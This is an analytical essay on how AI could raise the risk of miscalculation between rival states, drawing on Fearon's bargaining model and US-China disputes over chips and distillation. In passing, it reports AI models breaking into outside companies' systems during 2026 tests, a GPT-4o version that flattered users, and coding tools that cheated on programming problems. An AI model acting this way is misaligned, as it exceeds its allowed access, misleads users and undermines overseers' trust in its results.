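# Escalation over AI and escalation through AI: how AI could raise the risk of miscalculation between rival states

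## Escalation and miscalculation between rival states

Rival states sometimes end up in conflicts larger than either government wanted, or in wars that both would have preferred to avoid. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Miscalculation is a decision based on a false belief about a rival's power, intentions or likely response. Strategists developed much of the theory of both during the Cold War, and more recent work, including *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021), applies it to artificial intelligence (AI).

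The definition of escalation used here follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that a threshold exists only in the minds of the people involved, so one side can cross the other's threshold without realising it. For example, late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target. Planners chose the missiles because they suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not yet faced cruise missiles in that conflict, saw their use as a major escalation.

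States can escalate deliberately or by accident. Cold War writers often pictured escalation as a ladder (Herman Kahn's, from 1965, had 44 rungs), but as RAND points out, people don't climb ladders by accident. A steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom is a more accurate picture, because people can go down it on purpose or by slipping.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

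A government escalates deliberately when it knows that an act will or may cross a threshold and goes ahead anyway. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but does not expect the act to escalate the conflict. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and advanced into North Korea. Officials on the UN side considered the possibility that China might intervene, but dismissed it. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China then sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the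 advance towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked the intervention. Later work with Chinese records suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin for the first time the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Mechanical failure and bad navigation are the obvious causes, but soldiers who misunderstand or ignore their orders can also cause accidental escalation.

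The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A threat of punishment may stop a rival from escalating deliberately, but it does not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the rival does not know it is crossing a line and has to be told where the line is. Preventing accidents takes reliable equipment, clear orders and training. These remedies can conflict. RAND warns that measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and that measures meant to reassure it may suggest a reluctance to fight and so invite deliberate escalation. Real episodes also combine different kinds of escalation, as when bombs fell on London by accident and Britain decided to bomb Berlin in response.

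According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, few conflicts seem to have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, although incidents can escalate a crisis. In Korea, for example, China's leaders ordered their army across the border, and it was officials in Washington who held the false belief. The side that deliberately escalates can also be mistaken, as in the submarine campaign. The main question is therefore how governments come to authorise wars based on beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and the standard tool for explaining this is a model of bargaining.

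### The bargaining model of war

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle to be why states fight anyway, and argued that most of the usual explanations do not address it. The lack of a world government to stop wars, or each side's expectation of gain, does not explain why the two sides did not strike a deal that was better for both.

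In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A and B the amounts *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is therefore worth, on average, *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B would rather settle if A gets less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because both costs are above zero, there is always a range of settlements between those limits, called the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

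If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the stake, war is worth 0.5 of the stake to A and 0.3 to B. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the stake is better than war for both sides.

The cost *c* is a state's expected losses relative to how much it values what it thinks it could win. A government that cares a great deal about the prize can therefore have a low *c* even if it expects heavy losses.

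The result also assumes that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake and that the stake can be divided. Fearon considers both assumptions mild. Even when a stake looks indivisible, governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. He suspects that when they fail to do so, domestic politics is usually the reason. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over a stake that looked indivisible, namely which prince would take the Spanish throne.

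Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A believes its chance of winning is 0.85, while B still puts A's chance at 0.6. A will demand at least 0.75 and B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal exists, even though both governments are acting sensibly given what they believe. Had A made a smaller error and put its chance at 0.75, it would have settled for anything above 0.65, and B could have agreed. The range of possible deals disappears once the gap between the two estimates reaches the combined costs of war, here 0.2. A smaller error can therefore start a war when the two sides expect those costs to be lower.

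### Private information and the commitment problem

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. If they disagree, each must know something that the other does not about its weapons, its plans or how much it is willing to suffer. But this leaves unexplained why they don't share what they know, since both could gain by doing so and finding the deal.

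Rival states also want the best terms they can get, which stops them from being open about their strength and resolve. A state has reason to exaggerate both to win concessions. It may also have reason to hide its strength, because an enemy that knows the war plan can prepare for it. This combination of private information and incentives to misrepresent it is the first failure that Fearon identifies.

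He illustrates this concealment with the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. These estimates added up to well over 100 percent, and Russia refused to make real concessions. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not use either fact in the negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

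The opposite problem arose in July 1914, when a true warning sounded like a bluff. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have given the same warning whether or not it meant to fight, so the Germans learned little from it.

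War can follow even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and its cost is still 0.1, but A doesn't know whether B's cost is 0.1 or 0.3. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. It will accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise the demand leads to a war worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, the larger demand gives A more on average, and A knowingly accepts a risk of war that may be close to one half. B would like to warn A off, but it has the same reason to sound tough whether it would fight or give in.

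A warning is credible only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Mobilising troops meets this condition, as does making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. These steps also make it harder to back down, which is why Fearon thinks they will not in general remove the danger of miscalculation and may even increase it.

The second failure, a commitment problem, can occur even when neither side has secrets. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would have reason to break it later, and no authority can enforce it. The most important case here is a state that is gaining power and cannot bind itself not to exploit that power later.

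Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in fighting is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, the model helps explain what makes war more or less likely but is little help in predicting whether a particular crisis will lead to war.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

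Commitment problems underlie both preventive and preemptive attacks. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from growing stronger later, and a preemptive attack when a rival seems about to strike. Jack Levy, who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, distinguishes them by what the attacker anticipates and writes that preemption aims to secure the advantage of moving first.

A state considering preventive war may have years to decide, and its rival need not be planning an attack. Fearon says the declining state typically fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He judges preventive motives to be more common and important than preemptive ones, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. A state considering preemption has only days or hours, and its decision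 depends on how much it could gain by striking first and on how each side interprets the other's preparations.

### The security dilemma and crisis stability

Those preparations are hard to read because most weapons can serve more than one purpose. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whether or not Britain intended to. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked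 to Germany.

In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can tell the weapons apart, a rival can arm for defence without alarming it. When defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race tends to settle down. When attack is easier, each build-up calls for a bigger reply, and waiting becomes dangerous in a crisis.

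Fearon finds the security dilemma unconvincing as an explanation of war. He says an arms race may frighten both sides, but frightened states can still bargain, and anyone making the argument needs to show what stops them. His objection seems right. The dilemma can still explain how suspicion and arms build up, but it doesn't explain how that buildup leads to war.

Part of that step is the loss of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines the wider term, strategic stability, as the absence of any incentive for nuclear-armed adversaries either to strike first in a crisis or to expand their nuclear arms. In the bargaining model, a first-strike advantage shrinks the range of peaceful divisions that both sides will hold to. In the earlier case, where each side's cost is 0.1, suppose that A's chance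 of winning is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. A will now hold to a division only if it gets at least 0.55, and B only if A gets at most 0.65, so the range is half what it was. If the advantage widens to 0.7 against 0.5, the two limits meet at 0.6. Both sides would still prefer a settlement to war, but neither could rely on the other to keep it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated the psychology with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to, and so on, until shooting first looks like self-defence.

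Such fears do not necessarily build on each other until one side attacks. Schelling modelled two players, each with a small, known probability of attacking irrationally, and did not find the gradual build-up that intuition suggests. The game ended either with no deliberate attack or with both players attacking. Robert Powell, in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), likewise studied games that stay completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage. Fearon adds that even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of the first blow, they did not reason that war was bound to come whatever the diplomats agreed. He treats first-strike advantages as making other causes of war worse, because they narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so a smaller misjudgement is enough for the two sides to miss it.

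### What the rational model omits

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that reasons correctly. He deliberately sets aside leaders whose biases distort their judgment, leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the harm, and analysts who draw different conclusions from the same evidence because the problem is too complicated for them.

The model's largest omission is misperception. Before 1914, both sides generally believed that attack had the advantage. Observers had watched Bismarck win quick wars at low cost and expected the next one to go the same way, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis thinks the governments would have negotiated much more seriously had they known the real costs. In the model's terms, both sides had set *c* far too low, and exchanging private information would not have corrected an error they shared.

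The way governments make decisions can also lead to miscalculation. Schelling wrote of an "imperfect process of decision", in which a choice made in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are finished, or what an official with delegated authority thinks his superiors would want. Faulty information, panic and mechanical failure add to the risk. In 1914 the German chancellor badly wanted to keep Britain out of the war, but his army's mobilisation plan required it to cross into Belgium, which Britain had a treaty commitment to defend. According to RAND, nobody outside the army could have explained this to him. Fink (2019) observes that the steps each side takes to ready its forces for a possible war may also conflict with the political steps meant to prevent it.

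Time pressure makes miscalculation more likely. A government needs hours or days to check a report, ask the other side what it meant and find out what its own forces are doing, and if it fears a disarming strike, it may not believe it has that long. Jervis argued that states able to survive a surprise attack need not act at the first ambiguous sign of a threat and can wait to see what the other side does.

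## The difference between escalation over AI and escalation through AI

Escalation over AI occurs when states are competing for an advantage in AI and one of them does something dangerous to gain a lead or deny one to a rival. Escalation through AI occurs when an AI system's use, error or misuse helps cause a dangerous act or the false belief behind it. The dispute in that case can be about something other than AI.

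Suppose a government bombs a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is escalation over AI, even if the planners and pilots used no AI. Escalation through AI can arise from a dispute about anything. For example, software might mistake a routine exercise in satellite pictures for preparations for an invasion, leading the government that relies on it to put its forces on alert.

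### Two counterfactual tests

The stake test is to imagine that neither state cared who led in AI. If the dispute would then disappear, AI is the stake. The means test is to imagine that people with older tools had done the same job. If the dangerous act or false belief would then not have occurred, AI helped cause it.

The means test works only if the imagined people do the job about as well as real people could. If they had the software's speed and made its mistakes, replacing the software with them would never change the outcome, so no use of AI would count as a cause.

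The presence of AI in a crisis is also not enough to show escalation through AI. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko gave a false warning of an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the error had nothing to do with machine learning, the method behind today's AI. If a modern system gave the same false alarm, it would be wrong to blame AI without some reason to think that the older equipment would not have given it.

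AI might change whether the officer believes an alarm. Horowitz worries that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could keep a future officer in Petrov's position from doubting what the screen shows. The escalation would then still be through AI, even though older tools would have produced the same alarm, because the officer would not have believed it coming from them.

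### The four combinations

A case can pass either test without passing the other, so there are four combinations.

When a government uses ordinary missiles or saboteurs against a rival's AI programme, AI is the stake in the conflict but not the means of escalation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss strikes on data centres. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but add that either might still risk nuclear war to avoid facing a rival with a decisive advantage.

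If a video of a massacre fabricated with AI leads a government to send troops across a disputed border, AI is the means of escalation but not the subject of the dispute. Leaders in the United States and Pakistan have already reacted to AI-generated images, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Skilled forgers could perhaps make the same video without AI, but if that took weeks, the crisis might be over before they finished.

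A single incident could involve both. For example, a state might send a spy plane to photograph a rival's largest data centre, and the rival's AI-controlled air-defence system might mistake it for a bomber and shoot it down. The plane would be there only because of the rivalry in AI, and a human crew might have recognised it as a spy plane.

Many crises involve neither kind of escalation. In the autumn of 2020 Beijing read a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) describes how US officials used defence channels to tell China that no attack was planned or under way. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* gives earlier examples, including the Taiwan Strait crises of 1995 and 1996 and the 2001 incident involving an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft. China and the United States were capable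 of dangerous misunderstandings long before they competed over AI, so the question is how much AI adds to an existing risk.

### Hard cases

An AI-run cyberattack on a rival's AI laboratory can be escalation both over AI and through AI. It is escalation over AI if the attacker wanted to slow the rival's research. To count as escalation through AI as well, the use of AI must have made a difference. For example, the AI might have got through defences that would have stopped human hackers, or done more damage than the government had ordered. If human hackers would have broken in and done the same damage, the attack is escalation over AI only.

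A false estimate is harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) to assess a rival's AI research. The model wrongly reports that a breakthrough is months away, and the government orders an attack. This is clearly escalation over AI. It is also escalation through AI if human analysts would have avoided the mistake, but their record is poor. In the 1950s Americans came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and AI Frontiers notes that both were mythical.

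AI is also harder to assess than bombers, because outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre but cannot easily tell what the models inside can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that such uncertainty may raise tensions even if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, turns out not to be close. Given this uncertainty, human analysts could have made the same mistake. To show that the model was a cause, an investigator would need evidence such as a source it invented, or signs that officials trusted it more than they would have trusted a person.

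Because escalation is an increase in a conflict, the stake test works better when applied to a particular step than to the whole dispute. China and the United States would disagree about Taiwan even if nobody cared about AI, so a war over the island, with its chip factories as one motive among several, fails the test if the test is applied to the whole dispute. A step such as a blockade passes if it would not have happened when it did without the rivalry in AI. Rendall and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they write that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

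Fearon's bargaining model shows one way this could happen, because it measures the expected losses from war relative to the value of the prize. Suppose each side's expected losses equal 0.1 of what it thinks the island is worth, which leaves a bargaining range of 0.2. If the chip factories double the island's value to both sides and the expected losses stay the same, each side's losses fall to 0.05 of the island's value and the range falls to 0.1. A disagreement about the odds of winning then needs to be only half as large to rule out a deal. The factories could also widen the range, since a war might destroy them and so raise the expected losses. If the increase in the island's value has the larger effect, the war is partly over AI.

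Finally, a company's model might break into a foreign firm's systems without orders from any state, much as models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. The break-in passes the means test if human testers would have stayed within their instructions. It counts as escalation only if a government regards it as a significant step in a conflict, most likely because it suspects the other government of being behind it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly interpret system failures as hostile intent. If the victim is an AI developer and its government concludes that a rival is stealing its research, the case is escalation both over AI and through AI.

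### How the two kinds differ in practice

| | Escalation over AI | Escalation through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually national leaders | Leaders, but also commanders, operators or company staff |
| Is the act intended? | Usually | Sometimes |
| Usual time scale | Months or years | Minutes to days |
| Fact misjudged | How near the rival is to a decisive lead, and what it would do with one | What has just happened, who did it and whether they meant to |
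| Fitting remedy | Openness about capabilities and believable limits on the use of a lead | Testing, human checks and a quick way to ask the other side what happened |

These tendencies have exceptions. A government might have to decide quickly whether to attack a rival's AI programme if the rival's systems had visibly begun to improve themselves at a runaway pace. Rendall and colleagues think this is when a government would be most willing to risk war. Escalation through AI can also be slow, for instance if slanted AI-written reports harden a government's view of its rival over several years.

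The most important difference between escalation over AI and escalation through AI is in their remedies. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two bargaining failures, private information and the commitment problem, to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious. The first state to develop superintelligence might become too strong for anyone to hold it to its earlier promises. Delaney puts the chance of such an advantage above 50 percent for a country that develops superintelligence alone. A reader who had also studied the question put it below 10 percent, and rival governments could disagree just as widely.

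Delaney proposes openness about capabilities and ways to make promises binding. Openness helps when a government overestimates its rival, but when the rival really is about to pull ahead, it confirms the fear and, Delaney accepts, could make war more likely. In that case, some assurance about how the leading state will behave would help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could provide it, and suggests that making adversaries more confident that they "would not be trampled" might be enough to avert a preventive war.

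None of this would help an officer who has ten minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about accidents involving military AI, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum where the US and Chinese governments would discuss AI incidents. Either might help governments recognise that an incident was a malfunction, but would not reassure a government that has understood its rival correctly and fears what that rival will do with a decisive lead.

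### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental cases

Escalation over AI and escalation through AI can each be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental.

A planned attack on a rival's data centres is deliberate escalation over AI. Escalation is inadvertent if a government seizes a ship carrying smuggled chips, expecting only a protest, but the rival treats the seizure as an act of war. It is accidental if hackers ordered only to copy a laboratory's files shut down its cooling system by mistake and start a fire.

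Escalation through AI is deliberate when a government sends AI agents to disable a rival's power grid, knowing that this crosses a line and that no human team could do it. It could be inadvertent when a navy uses AI to track a rival's missile submarines because the tracking is useful. The rival may conclude that it is losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when a company's model breaks into a foreign firm, since no responsible authority intended the break-in.

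### Similar distinctions in other work

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats war arising from the race to develop AI as a second-order effect, separate from "the direct consequences of the deployment or use of AI itself". It concludes that managing this danger depends more on relations between states than on how developers build or deploy AI.

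Most lists of the ways AI could lead to war mix the two kinds or cover only one. Horowitz describes four pathways to nuclear instability:

- errors in AI-based early warning
- AI surveillance that exposes submarines and mobile missile launchers
- uncrewed craft that carry nuclear weapons
- conventional wars so fast that leaders fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision

All four pathways are escalation through AI. Horowitz limits the article to AI built for specific tasks and leaves out AGI, so it doesn't cover a contest over who gets AGI first. The surveillance pathway comes closest to escalation over AI. A state that feared for its submarines might strike first in a crisis, which would be escalation through AI. Or it might attack the rival's AI programme before the tracking system worked, which would also be escalation over AI. Horowitz also gives the case against each pathway.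 For example, faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. He says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND cover both kinds in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. Of their six pathways, only preventive war is clearly escalation over AI. Accidents, bad advice from decision-support tools, easier aggression, and a shift in the balance of power when AI-equipped forces tempt a government to attack are all escalation through AI. In the remaining pathway, AI causes social upheaval and leaders deflect the anger towards a foreign enemy. This fits the definition of escalation through AI as worded, but including it would bring in almost any effect AI has on an economy, so it makes more sense to leave it out. The RAND researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly.

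*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses a different scheme based on what states need to do: project force, command resources and understand their surroundings. It puts the possibility of a decisive advantage under force, and races and preemption under resources, so its discussion of escalation over AI is split between two categories.

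### Crises that mix the two

A real crisis would rarely involve only one kind of escalation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) discusses strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure alongside AI-enabled hostile acts short of open war, which could turn a minor crisis into a major one. Each kind can also make the other more likely. A race for AI speeds up the automation of weapons, creating more chances for error. According to a second Tsinghua CISS text, a failure may look intentional, and talk of an "AI race" worsens the distrust between Washington and Beijing.

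The objection is correct about crises, but the distinction is meant to separate causes, and one crisis can have several. It is useful because a policy can reduce one kind of risk while increasing the other. For example, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that fast and reasonably open development would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps is mainly concerned with false beliefs about who is ahead, while Brundage's argument applies most directly to systems that fail or that someone misuses. Both could be right, in which case faster development would make escalation over AI less likely and escalation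 through AI more likely.

Mixed cases also complicate any estimate of the total risk. Suppose that of 100 possible crises, 6 would be over AI and 8 through AI, with 3 counted in both figures. Adding the two figures would give 14, but AI would matter in only 11 crises. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies a similar problem in its analysis of how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. Treating each pathway separately overstates the total risk where pathways share a cause, and understates it where they make each other worse.

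## Competitive steps short of force

So far the United States and China have competed over AI mainly through trade rules and accusations. Each government tries to keep valuable technology from the other, and the US military is hurrying to adopt AI before its rivals do. These steps are nonviolent, but they affect what each side believes about the other's intentions and about how far it might fall behind.

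### US chip controls

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable AI models, and American companies such as Nvidia design most of these chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted their export to China. But a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still use them over the internet by renting them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

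The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule on this remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on an official scale of chip performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the largest training clusters contain. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the US. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February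 2027 to get a licence.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same chip can train a model for a hospital or a navy, so a measure against China's military power also holds back its economy. This is the security dilemma again, and BIS adds to the difficulty by now calling AI chips "super intelligence" chips in the title of its press release. A Chinese analyst who already suspected the United States of trying to monopolise a decisive technology would see that title as support for the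 suspicion.

Beijing could also misread the timing as deliberate pressure, because the department announced the rule on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) suggests a domestic explanation. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and the US treasury secretary had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Beijing had no obvious way of knowing that an American official had been holding back for the sake of the relationship.

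China can respond by making more of its own chips, getting more out of the ones it has, or retaliating. Its commerce ministry said the rule broke with the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### China's proposed export controls

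China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The AI entries cover large models, agents and computing clusters. The strictest would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive state data and behind agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet, and technology that developers have already published would be exempt. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

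Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry is considering these controls to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malicious code. The ministry says that it has revised the catalogue routinely since 2001 and is not targeting any country.

American officials might doubt this, because the draft appeared five weeks after US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. They might also conclude that Chinese laboratories have made advances worth hiding. Neither conclusion follows from the draft, since any government would want to keep even ordinary defence software at home.

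Washington could respond with more restrictions, but it would gain little, because the draft leaves most of what Americans use untouched. The greater risk is that Washington would know less about Chinese AI. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which lets outsiders test them. If licensing made companies slower to publish, American analysts would have to guess more about how advanced Chinese AI is.

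### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can pass on particular skills cheaply, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

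On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, in violation of American companies' terms of use. CyberScoop lists the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wanted to protect American companies' technology, but they also implicated the Chinese state by writing that the developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

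China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common practice, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power. The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

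Distillation is legal and common, so the dispute is about permission, scale and the Chinese state's role. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records. It found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. American officials could easily mistake that encouragement for an order, while Chinese officials could see American companies' safeguards as part of a government blockade, even though the companies have commercial reasons to protect their models.

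The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told reporters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that China "can never get ahead" because it distils American models. If Bessent is wrong, the United States is underestimating a rival's strength. In Fearon's model, that kind of error can leave two sides with no deal that both will accept.

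For now, most of the response has come from companies. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. Their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

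### Why racing itself could be dangerous

A race can also be dangerous because competitors may neglect safety to win it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes this argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He notes that powerful governments and companies commonly believe that AI is essential to their future and that being first brings large benefits. Safe AI is hard to build, because developers cannot review all the data they train on and do not fully understand how their systems work. Careful testing takes time, so a developer that wants to be first is tempted to cut it short. Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure as they adopt AI, and the consequences of a fault to grow.

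A simple example shows why even cautious governments might hurry. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their systems fully, or if both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. A state that hurries while the other tests wins with probability 0.8. Each hurried system also causes expected damage of 12 to each state, because accidents spread.

| | The other state tests | The other state hurries |
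|---|---|---|
| **A state that tests expects** | 50 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| **A state that hurries expects** | 80 − 12 = 68 | 50 − 24 = 26 |

Each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry, and each can expect 26 instead of the 50 it would get if both tested. If the prize is worth only 30, hurrying gains a state 9 but loses it 12, so both test. Hurrying becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds 40. Each government acts on how large it believes the prize to be, so an exaggerated belief in a decisive advantage can cause haste even if no such advantage exists.

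Brundage's evidence comes from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. By 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing explains part of the change, but argues that if it explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding tools, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems.

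This is good evidence that competition shortens testing, but weaker evidence about competition between states, because the companies are American or British-American and compete with one another for customers. They might well have hurried even if China had no AI industry.

### The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy

The AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, is a better test of whether rivalry between states has the same effect. In the strategy, adopted on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The department must also be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

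Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and limits on data sharing. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to manage battles and support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

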